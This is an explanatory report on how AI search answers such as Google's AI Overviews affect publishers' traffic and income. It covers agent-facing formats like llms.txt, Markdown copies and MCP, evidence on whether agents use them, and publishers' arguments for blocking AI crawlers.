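# Why publishers resist making their websites readable to AI agents, and what AI answers do to their traffic and income

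## How search visits paid for websites, and what AI answers change

Publishers and AI companies disagree about how freely AI systems may read the web, and on what terms. A publisher here means anyone who puts content on the web and depends on readers finding it, from a national newspaper to a lone travel writer. Some developers and AI companies want publishers to prepare versions of their pages for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to fetch pages and act on websites for a user. Many publishers refuse, and others want payment first. Much of the disagreement is about money, because a typical website earns when a person visits it, and AI systems can now give people much of a page's content without the visit.

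### The older exchange

Search engines and websites have depended on each other for about two decades. Agarwal and Sen, who study how AI answers affect publishers, call this relationship symbiotic. Google's search works in three stages. First, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) called Googlebot finds a page and downloads its text, images and video. In the second stage, indexing, Google analyses the page, chooses a main version if several exist, and stores the result in a database called the index. In the third stage, serving, Google matches a user's query against the index and lists the pages it judges most relevant, based partly on things like the user's location and device. Each entry has a link and usually a snippet, which is a short extract from the page.

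Once the reader clicks, the site can earn money. Advertisers pay a small sum each time their ad is shown or clicked. A newspaper may persuade the reader to subscribe. A site that reviews kitchen equipment may link to a shop, which pays it a commission when the reader buys. Agarwal and Sen add benefits that come more slowly: the site learns what its audience likes, the reader starts to recognise its name, and an occasional visitor may become a regular one. So a visit can be worth much more than the advertising on a single page.

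Search engines and websites do not pay each other for crawling pages or sending readers. Google accepts no payment for crawling or ranking a page, and it does not guarantee that it will do either. It earns money from the advertisements it sells on its own results pages. Kanchwala, in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, put Google's revenue from search and other advertising at about $63.3 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The site lets the crawler copy its pages and gets readers in return. A site that objects can use robots.txt, a public file, to tell named crawlers what they may fetch, but compliance is voluntary. Most sites had little reason to object, since a page outside the index gets no readers from search.

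Publishers and platforms fought over this arrangement before AI answers. They disagreed about news aggregators, snippets, and whether a platform should pay for the content it links to. Those disputes raised some of the same issues as AI answers, because a long enough snippet can also answer a question by itself.

### Counting visits

Arguments about search traffic often use three terms. A referral is a visit to a site through a link on another site or service. A link's click-through rate is the share of its appearances that lead to a click. A zero-click search is one in which the user clicks no result.

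In an invented example, a recipe site's link appears in the results of 1,000 searches, and each searcher clicks at most one result. Eighty people click the site's link, 520 click another result, and 400 click nothing. The site receives 80 referrals, its click-through rate is 8%, and 40% of the searches are zero-click searches. If the site earns an average of two cents per visit, the 1,000 searches bring it $1.60.

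The recipe site's click-through rate falls when a searcher picks a rival's link, whereas the zero-click rate counts only searches that send no visit to any website. A zero-click search doesn't necessarily mean that a website has lost a reader, since people also abandon searches because they mistyped them or remembered the answer.

### One question through an AI Overview

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places at or near the top of its results for some searches. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, Google's Gemini language models write the summary from indexed web pages, and it appears with links to the sources. Google states in its documentation for website owners that an Overview appears only when its systems determine that it adds something to the ordinary results, and that often none appears.

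When Google does produce an Overview for the question "how long do I boil an egg?", it has already crawled and indexed the recipe site's page, along with thousands of others on the same subject. That part of the process is the same as before, but the steps after it are different.

The model may first turn the question into several. Google calls this step query fan-out in its 2026 guide to generative AI features in Search. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to further searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. For the egg, the extra searches might cover soft yolks, hard yolks, and whether to start in cold or boiling water.

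Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve relevant pages from the index for all of these searches. The AI systems extract the specific information they need from those pages, and the model uses it to write an answer. Giving a model fetched web pages on which to base a particular answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or more commonly grounding. It is meant to make answers accurate and current, since a model working only from its training may be wrong or out of date.

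Someone who searches for how long to boil an egg now sees an AI answer of a few sentences, which says that a soft yolk takes six or seven minutes and a hard one ten to twelve. Links to some of the source pages appear in or beside the text, and the usual list of results is further down. A searcher who distrusts the answer, or who also wants to know why the shells stick, may follow a link, but one who only wanted the cooking time probably won't.

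Before AI Overviews, that person would often have opened the recipe site to find the number of minutes, and would have seen its advertisements and newsletter form there. A snippet might occasionally have made the visit unnecessary, but it quotes only one page. An Overview removes more of the reasons to click because it combines several pages and, through fan-out, can also answer questions the searcher has not yet asked.

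The egg question is close to the worst case for a publisher, because the whole answer fits in a sentence and many sites could have supplied it. A summary of a long first-hand account of renovating a house leaves out much more, so readers have a better reason to visit the page.

### When the features arrived, and how many people use them

Google announced the launch of AI Overviews in the United States on 14 May 2024. The announcement, *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024), introduced them with the line "Let Google do the searching for you". According to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*, Google expected them to reach hundreds of millions of searchers within about a week and more than a billion by the end of that year.

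AI Mode came a year later. Reid (2025), in *AI in Search*, announced it for American users on 20 May 2025, and Google expanded it globally that October. Where an Overview sits on top of the usual results page, AI Mode largely replaces that page with a conversation: the user asks, reads a generated answer with links in it, and can ask again. Marini (2025), in *A closer look inside AI Mode*, called it a completely redesigned interface, and gave as a sample prompt a request for a weekend in Nashville with friends who like food, music and places off the beaten path. Few people would have typed that into a search box ten years earlier. Queries in AI Mode run about three times as long as traditional ones, Kanchwala reported from Alphabet's earnings call in October 2026. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.)

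AI Mode and ChatGPT's search function are answer engines, services that reply to a question with generated text instead of a list of links.

Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* reported in June 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion. These figures were still current in October, when EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* noted that Google had not disclosed how much the two audiences overlap. Adding the figures together would count many people twice. Overviews also appear without anyone asking for them, so the 2.5 billion may include people who scrolled straight past. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in September 2026, but that count is weekly and covers all uses of ChatGPT, most of which may be unrelated to search.

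Google's two features are becoming less distinct. Pichai (2026) told investors on the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. By October, the company was merging ordinary search into it as well.

### Training, grounding and live fetching

AI systems use web pages in three ways, and publishers have a different complaint about each.

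Developers first train a model by collecting an enormous quantity of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. A model trained on thousands of recipes can answer the egg question without opening a page. It has no particular page to link to, because the answer comes from patterns across all of those recipes. Training was never going to send readers to publishers, so their complaint is that a company copied their work and used it to build a product without asking or paying.

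Grounding happens when someone asks a question and the system retrieves specific pages to answer it. The system can name and link to those pages, so the reader may still visit them. Publishers who object to grounding are usually worried about losing that visit, because an answer drawn partly from their page competes with it for the same reader, just as that reader is looking for the information. News and other fresh material are especially exposed, because a model's training data cannot include this morning's events and the system has to retrieve them from someone's page.

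In live fetching, an agent opens a page while carrying out a task for a user. Google's guide gives booking a reservation and comparing product specifications as examples. The agent may analyse a screenshot of the page, inspect the DOM (the browser's internal map of everything on the page), or use the accessibility tree, a simplified version of that map that also serves screen readers for blind users. Suppose a user tells an agent to find a recipe for egg salad and order the ingredients. The agent loads a recipe page, then places an order on a supermarket's site. The supermarket makes a sale, so it has little reason to object. The recipe site pays to serve the page but earns nothing from the visit, because no person sees the advertisements.

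That difference explains a lot about who welcomes AI agents. A business that sells goods or rooms can profit from an agent's visit almost as well as from a person's, but a site that makes its money from attention needs people to look at its pages.

In practice the three uses are harder to separate. Google's guide covers two of them together, advising site owners to keep their content crawlable because its search models use it both "to learn patterns" and to give grounded responses. Some answer engines also fetch pages live to ground an answer, instead of relying on a stored index. A publisher may want to allow one use and refuse another, but whether it can depends on which crawlers and controls each company offers.

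### Does an answer replace a visit or lead to one?

Google and its critics have disagreed on this since the launch. In May 2024 a Google director told Search Engine Land that links inside AI Overviews had a higher click-through rate than ordinary search results, but the company would not give site owners separate click figures to check the claim. Google says that it designs both features to help people find and visit websites, that people who use them search more often, and that the answers show a wider range of links than a classic results page. Pichai said the AI features send websites billions of clicks a week.

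Critics see the same features as a one-sided trade. The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* argued in June 2026 that Google takes large amounts of material from the web for its answers and sends little traffic back, because readers have lost the habit of clicking through. Agarwal and Sen removed AI Overviews from some people's results and found that the summaries cut clicks to websites, though they describe it as an open question whether the summaries improve discovery or mainly reduce visits.

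A total of billions of clicks a week doesn't show how AI answers affect websites, because the same searches might have produced more or fewer clicks without them. A comparison of search with and without AI answers also has to account for each part of a site's income from search, which is the number of times its link appears, multiplied by the click-through rate, multiplied by what an average visit earns. An AI answer could lower the click-through rate while the number of appearances or the earnings per visit rises.

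If AI answers cut the recipe site's click-through rate from 8% to 5%, the same 1,000 searches bring it 50 visits instead of 80, and $1.00 instead of $1.60. To earn $1.60 again, the site would have to appear in 1,600 searches, or earn 3.2 cents from each visit instead of two.

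## Formats made for AI agents, and the case for offering them

A web page contains a lot that only a person with a screen needs. The recipe site's page on boiled eggs might hold two hundred words of advice, surrounded by a menu, a newsletter form, advertisements and the code that arranges all of this on a phone. Browsers read all of it as HTML, the language of web pages. Language models can read HTML too, but they process text in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters, and the extra material adds tokens. AI companies pay for computing by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once, a limit called its context window.

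Formats made for AI agents give software only the useful part of a site. They range from a simple text file, which takes minutes to write, to the most ambitious formats, which let an agent book a room.

### llms.txt

An llms.txt file is a short guide to a site, which the owner places at a predictable address, usually the site's top level. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed it in September 2024 and revised the proposal in August 2026. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, requires only a title. A summary may follow, and then lists of links under headings, each link with an optional note. An invented file for the recipe site could look like this:

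```
# Plain Kitchen

> Tested recipes for home cooks, with exact cooking times.

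## Recipes

- [Boiled eggs](/eggs/boiled.md): Times for soft and hard yolks
- [Egg salad](/eggs/salad.md): Serves four, takes 20 minutes

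## Optional

- [Our testers](/about.md): Who cooks the recipes, and how
```

An agent answering a question about egg salad opens this file, picks the second link and fetches only that page. By convention, it can skip the links under "Optional" when it has limited space in its context window.

Two older files resemble llms.txt but do different jobs. A sitemap lists all of a site's pages for search engines, and on a large site that list is far too long for a context window. A robots.txt file states what crawlers may fetch, whereas llms.txt blocks nothing. Some site owners still confuse robots.txt with llms.txt. In July 2026, Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, requested llms.txt and a longer companion file from roughly five million sites. In about a tenth of the successful replies, the site sent its robots.txt instead (Common Crawl, *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the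 July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026).

### Markdown copies of pages

The links in the sample end in ".md" because they lead to Markdown copies. Markdown is plain text with a few typed marks for headings, links and lists. A heading written as `<h2 class="recipe-step" id="soft">Soft yolks</h2>` in HTML becomes `## Soft yolks`, and the copies leave out the menus, advertisements and layout code.

An agent can get a page's Markdown copy from a separate address. Jeremy Howard's proposal forms this address by adding ".md" to the page's usual address or replacing its ending with ".md". Agents had no standard way to discover these copies, and *Changes* (2026), the notes to the revised proposal, describes this as the most common complaint. The revision therefore adds a link, invisible to readers, from each page to its Markdown copy.

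The alternative is content negotiation, in which the agent requests the page's ordinary address and specifies its preferred format. Browsers request HTML, but an agent that includes the line `Accept: text/markdown` in its request gets Markdown from any server that supports it. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, began offering the conversion as a service in February 2026, so its customers don't have to prepare second copies themselves. The sample reply in Cloudflare (2026) also includes the page's length, 725 tokens.

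Few large sites return Markdown to agents on request yet. Cloudflare took the 200,000 most visited domains, removed advertising servers and other sites that agents have no reason to visit, and scanned the rest. Of those, 3.9% returned Markdown (Jesus and Morrison, *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*).

### Structured data

Structured data labels the facts inside an ordinary page. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched its most common vocabulary, Schema.org, in 2011. A shop can add a block of JSON-LD, a format that lists the labels as names and values, to state that an item is a kettle, costs 39 dollars and is in stock. A program then doesn't have to work out from the layout which number is the current price and which is the crossed-out old price. *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) recommends these labels because they reduce ambiguity about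 what a site offers.

Many sites already have structured data because search engines use it to show things like star ratings in their results. Google advises site owners to keep it for that purpose, but says its AI search features don't require it.

### Interfaces that an agent can call

Other formats let an agent put a question to a site, or operate it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. To use it, a site owner runs a program called an MCP server, which offers agents a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain description and a definition of the input it accepts. In an example from Jesus and Morrison, a documentation site offers a single tool, "search", which takes a line of text. An agent connects, reads the list, selects a tool that suits the user's request, sends a query and receives the results as data. The owner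 builds the server once, and any agent that supports the protocol can use it.

In May 2025 Microsoft announced NLWeb, which lets people question a website in ordinary language. Its designer, R. V. Guha, helped create Schema.org, and NLWeb reuses the structured data that many sites already have. If someone asks a recipe site for a quick supper without dairy, the software searches the site's stored recipes, a language model ranks the matches, and the site returns them with Schema.org labels. Every NLWeb site is also an MCP server, so an AI agent can ask it the same questions as a person.

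The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, a draft with editors from Microsoft and Google, lets a web page offer its own JavaScript functions to an agent as tools. specification.website's *WebMCP* explains that the agent runs in the same browser as the page, for instance in a side panel, and that the site needs no separate server. A hotel could offer a function that takes two dates and a number of guests. Without one, the agent has to find the calendar in a screenshot and click through it, and may fail when the hotel redesigns the page. Chrome released an early preview in February 2026, though Brosset (2026) stressed at the time that the work belonged to Microsoft as much as to Google. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets many of the web's standards, hosts the group but has not put the draft on its standards track.

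Hardly any sites advertise an MCP server in the way the protocol's promoters propose. Jesus and Morrison found the proposed description file, or a similar catalogue of other interfaces, on fewer than 15 sites in their whole scan. Site builders such as Wix may spread the protocol faster than individual site owners do. Of the 584,107 llms.txt files Common Crawl collected, 41% came from Wix, whose template includes a line directing agents to an MCP address.

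### What adopters hope to gain

The adopters' best supported argument is that these formats use fewer tokens. TollBit, a marketplace where publishers deal with AI companies, converts its customers' pages to Markdown. Its chief executive, Toshit Panigrahi, says in Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* that this cuts tokens by 90% on average. Jesus and Morrison measured reductions of up to 80%.

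Most of that saving goes to the AI company, which pays for the tokens. The publisher could save on hosting, because a short text file costs less to send than a full page. An executive at a major news publisher told Digiday anonymously that this was one reason for testing WebMCP. openEHR, which publishes technical standards for health records, hoped for the same saving when it adopted llms.txt. It estimates that an AI system typically makes 10 to 16 searches at once for each user question.

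But when Dries Buytaert, who created the website software Drupal, made every page of his blog available in Markdown, the lighter copies didn't replace the heavier ones. In dri.es' *Markdown, llms.txt and AI crawlers*, he examines a month of traffic logs and reports that bots fetched both versions and that crawler traffic rose by about 7%, though some of that rise may have had other causes.

Adopters also expect better answers. openEHR wants assistants to quote its specifications correctly, and Panigrahi suggests that models will invent less when the text they get is easier to parse. Jesus and Morrison came closest to testing this when they asked an agent specific technical questions about several companies' software documentation. On Cloudflare's manual, which the company had reorganised for agents, the agent used 31% fewer tokens and reached the correct answer 66% faster than on the average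 site without such work. Those figures measure token use and speed but don't show how often the agent was wrong. Cloudflare also sells the services that the test promotes.

The larger potential benefit for publishers is visibility. People are moving to AI assistants, whose answers cite only a few sources. The argument is that a site agents can read efficiently is more likely to be cited. Cloudflare's *From ranking to recommended* compares the present with the early years of search and predicts that "the sites built for agents will be rewarded now".

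According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), page fetches that began with a question to an AI assistant increased more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. When Time launched its own AI agent, its editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, said that if people mostly use the internet through agents, then "Time also must adapt to that moment" (Axios, *Time launches new AI agent*, 2025).

The comparison with early search also implies that an early adopter's advantage should shrink as rivals adopt the same formats. Cloudflare says the bar is low because most sites have not yet adapted, but an answer with room for five links will still have five when every site offers Markdown.

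### Time and The Economist

Time has gone further than most publishers. In June 2026 it began converting all its web pages to Markdown. It blocks AI bots by default but sends approved ones to the Markdown copies, while people still get the full page. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told Digiday that easier access should improve the magazine's visibility in AI search. The 90% saving often mentioned alongside the project is TollBit's average across publishers, not a measurement of Time's pages.

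Visibility is more directly valuable to Time than to most magazines, because Time sells companies a service that helps shape how AI search describes their brands. In July it also began selling ads inside the Markdown copies. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. Each ad is a set of questions and answers about the brand, labeled "sponsored content", which the advertiser hopes an AI system will absorb and repeat to users. Mark Howard said that by then Time was getting more bot visits than human visits on most days.

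Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested Time articles under the names of different programs. Bots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received Markdown, and about a quarter of those pages carried an advertisement. Google's and Bing's crawlers received ordinary HTML. The advertisements came before the journalism and filled between 41% and 70% of the page. One took up 20 kilobytes of 30-kilobyte articles, though these were still much smaller than the 264 kilobytes of HTML that Lane received as an ordinary browser. Lane's first test wrongly suggested that Time blocked several of these bots, because Time's servers were refusing the testing software. The published findings come from a second test with a different tool.

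The Economist chose a much narrower trial. It offers agent-readable versions of marketing copy and of sales material aimed at businesses, all of which was already outside its paywall. Giving agents free articles could make a subscription less worth buying. Marketing copy doesn't carry that risk because nobody pays to read it, and an agent that repeats it to a possible customer gives the publisher free advertising.

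### Why a shop gains where an article may not

Shops and software companies are in much the same position as The Economist's marketing department. Like the supermarket that fills an agent's order, a shop makes money when somebody buys, whoever reads its prices. A software company gives its manual away because it earns money from the software. A programmer might ask a coding agent, which writes and edits programs, to add card payments to a website. The agent fetches a payment company's manual and writes code that works, and the company then collects a fee on every sale, even though no person has read the manual. Howard notes that llms.txt is used most for software documentation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini team all publish the file for their own developer manuals.

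Firms that sell expertise can benefit too. *Making your site visible to LLMs and AI agents* (Klubochkina and Turner, 2026) opens with the story of how Evil Martians, a software agency, won a client after the founders of a San Francisco start-up asked Claude to recommend a firm with senior engineers. Claude may have recommended the agency for its reputation rather than its file formats, but either way, a single contract could cover the cost of producing many Markdown pages.

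The recipe site earns its money from advertising, so 1,000 visits at two cents each bring in $20. If agents fetch its Markdown copies 1,000 times and ten people click through, it earns 20 cents. For a hotel, a single $150 booking would make the same 1,000 fetches worthwhile. The recipe site needs citations to bring in many more readers, or some other kind of payment, to make the format worth offering. Scott Messer, a consultant to publishers, told Digiday that without such a return the work is "pure cost".

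### Does anything read these files?

All of this assumes that agents fetch what sites prepare for them. The largest test comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) covers the 137,210 domains that used Ahrefs's web analytics and received traffic in May 2026. Ahrefs looked for an llms.txt file at the top level of each domain and checked that any file it found was Markdown, not an error page. It then counted a month of requests for these files and sorted the requests by user agent, the name a program gives when it asks for a page.

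About 38,000 domains, or 28%, had the file. For 97% of those, Ahrefs recorded no request at all during the month. The article's headline says that these files "never" get read, which is more than one month of data can show. The other 3%, about 1,100 files, received some 22,000 requests:

| Who made the request | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| General web crawlers and technology profilers | 24.7% |
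| Search-marketing audit tools | 21.7% |
| Unidentified programs | 14.9% |
| Tools and researchers studying llms.txt or scoring sites for AI readiness | 12.1% |
| AI agents, including coding agents | 10.5% |
| AI training crawlers | 5.3% |
| People | 4% |
| Link-preview bots in chat apps and social networks | 2.9% |
| AI assistants fetching a page for a user | 2.5% |
| AI search crawlers | 1.1% |

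The bots in the last two rows, which are the relevant ones for a publisher hoping for citations, made 792 requests in a month, or about one for every 48 files. Even that is an upper limit on use, since a bot can fetch a file without using it. AI bots never requested an llms.txt file from a domain that lacked one, so none of their requests failed because a site didn't have the file.

Ahrefs has an interest in the subject because it sells the log-analysis tool the article recommends. Its own crawlers made about a tenth of the requests. Its customers follow search marketing more closely than most site owners, so 28% overstates how common the file is. Originality.ai found it on 36,120 of more than three million sites in May 2026, about 1%, although PPC Land (2026) reports that this was nearly nine times the figure of a year earlier.

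Other logs also contain few requests for llms.txt from AI assistants. Buytaert's blog, dri.es, received 52 requests for the file in a month, all from search-marketing tools. He reports about 5,000 such requests out of 400 million across the sites hosted by Acquia, the company he co-founded. Evil Martians' *Which AI actually reads your site?* (2026) reports 593 requests for llms.txt and its longer companion file in September and October. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 43 of them, and all other named assistants together made four.

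The number of files has still grown, partly because many site owners publish one without having decided to. Common Crawl traced 68% of the files it collected to templates, mostly from site builders and plug-ins. Nearly a quarter of the files contained no links, though the format is mainly meant to list useful links.

Markdown copies are used mainly by coding agents. Evil Martians logged about 62,000 requests over the two months from agents fetching pages for a person, against 84,000 page views by people. The agents fetched Markdown 56% of the time, and Claude Code accounted for 94% of those fetches. Chat assistants, including ChatGPT, fetched it in only 0.9% of their requests. The agency's site attracts programmers, who are the most likely to use coding agents, so a newspaper would probably see a smaller share. On Buytaert's blog, the bot that opens pages during ChatGPT conversations fetched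 Markdown in 8 of 13,864 requests, while OpenAI's search crawler chose it for 23% of its fetches.

These habits suit software manuals better than newspapers, since a newspaper's readers are more likely to ask a chat assistant about the news than to send a coding agent to fetch it. Time magazine gets around this problem by sending Markdown to approved bots whether or not they ask for it.

AI agents may read a site without citing it. walshy.dev's *Stop shipping AI files nobody reads* describes an analysis that found no correlation between having llms.txt and being cited by language models. Only one of the 50 most-cited domains in that sample had the file. The top sites may be cited because they are famous, so this can't rule out a small benefit for an unknown site, but it doesn't support the argument that offering the file makes a site more visible. In Time's case, Digiday judged in July that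 it was too early to say how far Markdown pages could protect a publisher from falling search traffic.

### Google's two positions

Google appeared to contradict itself on these formats in May 2026. Its search guide, in a section on myths, told website owners that they don't need llms.txt, Markdown or special markup to appear in Google's results or AI features, because Google Search doesn't use them. Within days, Chrome's Lighthouse, a tool that audits web pages, began checking sites for an llms.txt file. Google's documentation for the check, *llms.txt*, warns that agents may need longer to work out how a site is organised if it has no such file. Search Engine Journal's *Google's llms.txt Guidance Depends On Which Product You Ask* compared the two statements. The Lighthouse check is mild, however, because it reports a server error as a fault but marks a missing file "Not Applicable".

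The statements cover different situations. Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring* lists llms.txt with WebMCP, accessibility and stable page layout, all of which matter to an agent that has already reached a site. Google's *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* (June 2026) says that ordinary search optimisation principles apply while an agent is looking for websites, and that the new tools are for what it does once it arrives.

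When a search consultant challenged him, John Mueller, who speaks for Google's search team, similarly called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read developer documentation, Linehan reports. In June he added that language models can't use the file to tell one website from another (Southern, 2026, *Google's Mueller Says llms.txt Can't Help LLMs Differentiate Sites*). An agent normally opens the file after it has picked the site, too late to influence the choice.

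Google has since softened the wording of its search guide. Montti (2026) noted the change in June in *Google's Updated Guidance Now Says It's "Fine" To Use LLMs.txt*. According to the newer wording, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents*, keeping such a file "will neither harm nor help" a site's visibility or rankings in Google.

Google's statement is better evidence here than an outsider's logs because Google is describing its own system. A publisher who wants to appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode therefore gains nothing from Markdown copies. Shops can instead send Google their product details through its Merchant Center service, which Google says can help those products appear in AI answers.

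## The case for refusing

Some publishers would reject these formats even if every agent read them, because they object to supplying AI companies on the present terms. Many gave their reasons to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, when it proposed limits on how Google uses websites in AI answers. The CMA opened the consultation on 28 January 2026 and published the responses on 18 March (*Google's general search and search advertising services*). Publishers such as the Guardian and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, wanted stricter limits, so they had reason to put their case strongly. Independent site owners have made similar arguments on their blogs.

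Publishers refuse in different ways. They can decline to add a format for AI agents, ask crawlers to stay out, or block them. A good argument for one of these may be a poor argument for the others.

### Three degrees of refusal

The mildest refusal is to leave the site unchanged, adding nothing for agents. Martech Zone's *Why I Haven't Implemented llms.txt… And Likely Won't* takes this position, although its author wants AI platforms to read and cite the site. Declining to add a format withholds little, because an agent can usually read any page that a person can. walshy.dev recommends going without a separate format as the better way to serve agents, since clean HTML works for both people and software.

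A publisher can also ask crawlers to stay out, usually in robots.txt. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to fetch nothing from the site:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Travel Lemming's *Web Publishers Should Block AI Bots. Here's Why & How* (2025), by the owner of an independent travel site, lists 13 programs to exclude in this way. It also suggests stating the refusal in a publisher's terms of service, though a crawler can ignore both measures.

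Blocking is stricter, because the site's server, or a service such as Cloudflare, refuses to send the page to any program it recognises as an AI bot. In May 2026 Reuters and Time began blocking all AI bots except those on an approved list, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Blocks can fail, though. *Publishers of the World, Unite!* (2026), by Define Media Group, a consultancy that advises publishers, describes how Exa, a search service for AI companies, obtained a paywalled article as Markdown in 0.19 seconds, before the paywall script had finished loading. Only 4% of the 220 publishers the consultancy checked had named Exa's crawler among those they excluded.

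Blocking bots also keeps out some people. Willison (2024) quotes the writer Molly White, who warns that any limit on bots will let some through and "prevent some humans from accessing the site". Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* adds that an AI tool that opens one page at a user's request is very different from a crawler that copies the whole site. If publishers are allowed to block every program people use to read a page, Techdirt argues, blind people could lose their screen readers.

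Google is a special case because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI answers, so a publisher that blocks it disappears from both. Neil Vogel, who runs People Inc., the American company behind People magazine, said in September 2025 that Google still brought 25% to 30% of its visits, too many to give up, according to Fortune (2025). News Media Europe (2026), a trade body, calls this position "compelled consent".

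The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give British publishers control over how its AI uses their pages. DMG Media had asked for more in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*. It argued that publishers can't see whether Google respects their wishes once Googlebot has collected a page, whereas they could block a separate AI crawler themselves. People Inc. still allowed Googlebot in August 2026 because it feared losing search visits, according to Digiday's *People Inc. CEO*, which covers Vogel's remarks to investors.

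### Agents don't see advertisements or subscribe

An AI agent does not look at advertisements or subscribe, and the person who sent it may have no reason to visit the site once they have the answer. A publisher that depends on advertising or subscriptions therefore loses income unless AI answers send it enough readers to replace those who no longer visit.

Advocates of agent-facing formats don't dispute that agents skip advertising. The site specification.website, which recommends llms.txt, lists "no ads to strip" among the format's advantages. For a writer whose site carries ads, that is a drawback. Matthew Butterick, a writer and lawyer who has brought lawsuits against AI companies, argues more broadly in *AI scraping & "publicly available web data"* that many people who write on the web benefit only if human beings read their work.

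Chatbots send few readers back to publishers. Define Media Group cites estimates from Similarweb, which measures web traffic, that generative AI supplied 0.27% of visits to American news and media sites in April 2026, while search engines supplied 23%. The 0.27% includes chatbots such as ChatGPT but not Google's AI features. Josh London of Reuters told Digiday that the company began blocking because it saw an "imbalance" between the value it provided and the value it received.

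Bots can also reduce what a site earns from its human visitors. Advertising companies watch for invalid traffic, which includes visits by software that could be part of a fraud. An executive at Aditude, an advertising technology firm, told Digiday that AI crawlers had triggered invalid-traffic warnings on some sites, and that advertising partners had switched off automated ad sales there even though they knew a crawler was responsible.

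Some publishers, however, think they may be turning away readers who would have paid. For *Publishers reassess their block-all-AI-bots stance*, Digiday interviewed four executives who were now unsure about their companies' hard line on bots. At least one was seeing more visits from AI platforms. Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, goes further in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (2026). He says that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites", so publishers should format their work for AI as well as for people and treat AI services as a way to distribute it. Axios is better placed than most to do this because it has newsletters and events to fall back on, and it works with other companies that want to appear in AI answers.

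The argument for refusing holds for publishers that depend on advertising or subscriptions, but only against bots that send few readers. The Atlantic does roughly this. According to Digiday, its staff recorded in a spreadsheet how many readers and subscribers each crawler brought, and the magazine blocked those that brought too few. Define Media Group says one blocked bot tried to get in 564,000 times in a week. A publisher following this method would admit a crawler that brought subscribers, and might give it a page that is easier to read.

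### The site does the work and the AI company saves the money

Markdown pages mostly save AI companies money, but the publisher has to produce and update them. If it gets nothing in return, it is doing unpaid work for another business.

Martech Zone says that adopting llms.txt properly would mean maintaining a "Markdown-curated parallel universe" of the site. Somebody would have to rewrite its main resource pages in Markdown, then update the copies whenever the originals changed. The site already describes its content through headings, categories and structured data, so most of this work would be redundant. Martech Zone also doubts that the format will last, and expects robots.txt to develop into a fuller set of instructions for AI crawlers.

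Some browser developers object on principle to giving agents a second version of a page. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, on WebMCP's tools for agents. The team says that if an agent can't work out how to use a page, the page's own labels are inadequate. Better labels would also help people who use screen readers, while a separate description for agents helps only agents. That description may also be false, because WebMCP's specification doesn't guarantee that a tool's description matches what it does.

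For small sites, crawlers can be a bigger burden than file formats. The web developer Matthias Ott runs a personal site on shared hosting, where many customers use the same server. His *Webspace Invaders* describes so much crawler traffic that the hosting company had to take emergency measures. Ott adds that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has seen the same surge. People tend to visit a site for something specific, but crawlers read everything, including pages hardly anyone opens.

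Software such as Wix's and Cloudflare's now does much of the work that Martech Zone's author wants to avoid. In March 2026, Yoast, which makes website plug-ins, released a feature that gathers a site's structured data into one map, so that an agent doesn't have to piece it together from thousands of pages. Joost, who co-founded Yoast, describes the feature in *Standards don't prove themselves*. Such tools may take only a few minutes to set up.

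This argument is weak now that most of the labour is gone. It is still a sensible reason not to write files by hand, particularly since chat assistants seldom read llms.txt, but it is not a reason to keep agents out. WebKit's objection is stronger because it applies even when the second version takes no extra work. Ott's problem is a reason to limit or block heavy crawlers. Lighter pages should in theory reduce the load, but when Dries Buytaert offered Markdown on dri.es, bots fetched both versions.

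### The content feeds a competing product

The complaint publishers make most often, and most angrily, is that AI companies use their work to compete with them. They argue that an AI answer built from a publisher's work meets the same need as the original page, so readers who have the answer don't go on to the page. "You cannot take our content to compete with us," Vogel said in September 2025 (Business Today, 2025).

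In *Feedback on Publisher Conduct Requirements on Google's general search services* (2026), an anonymous company that calls itself one of the world's largest publishers told the CMA that Google used to be like a highway that charged a toll on the way to other people's businesses. The company says Google is now "rebuilding themselves as the destination", and that if visits to publishers fall towards zero, so will the return on producing anything new.

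DMG Media thinks the competition extends beyond individual articles to the style and editorial judgement that a newspaper spent years developing. It argues that a model could learn these through fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, with repeated testing on users. It says Google would use this to keep people on its own pages, where it sells advertisements. DMG Media infers this from Google's incentives and gives no evidence from inside Google's systems.

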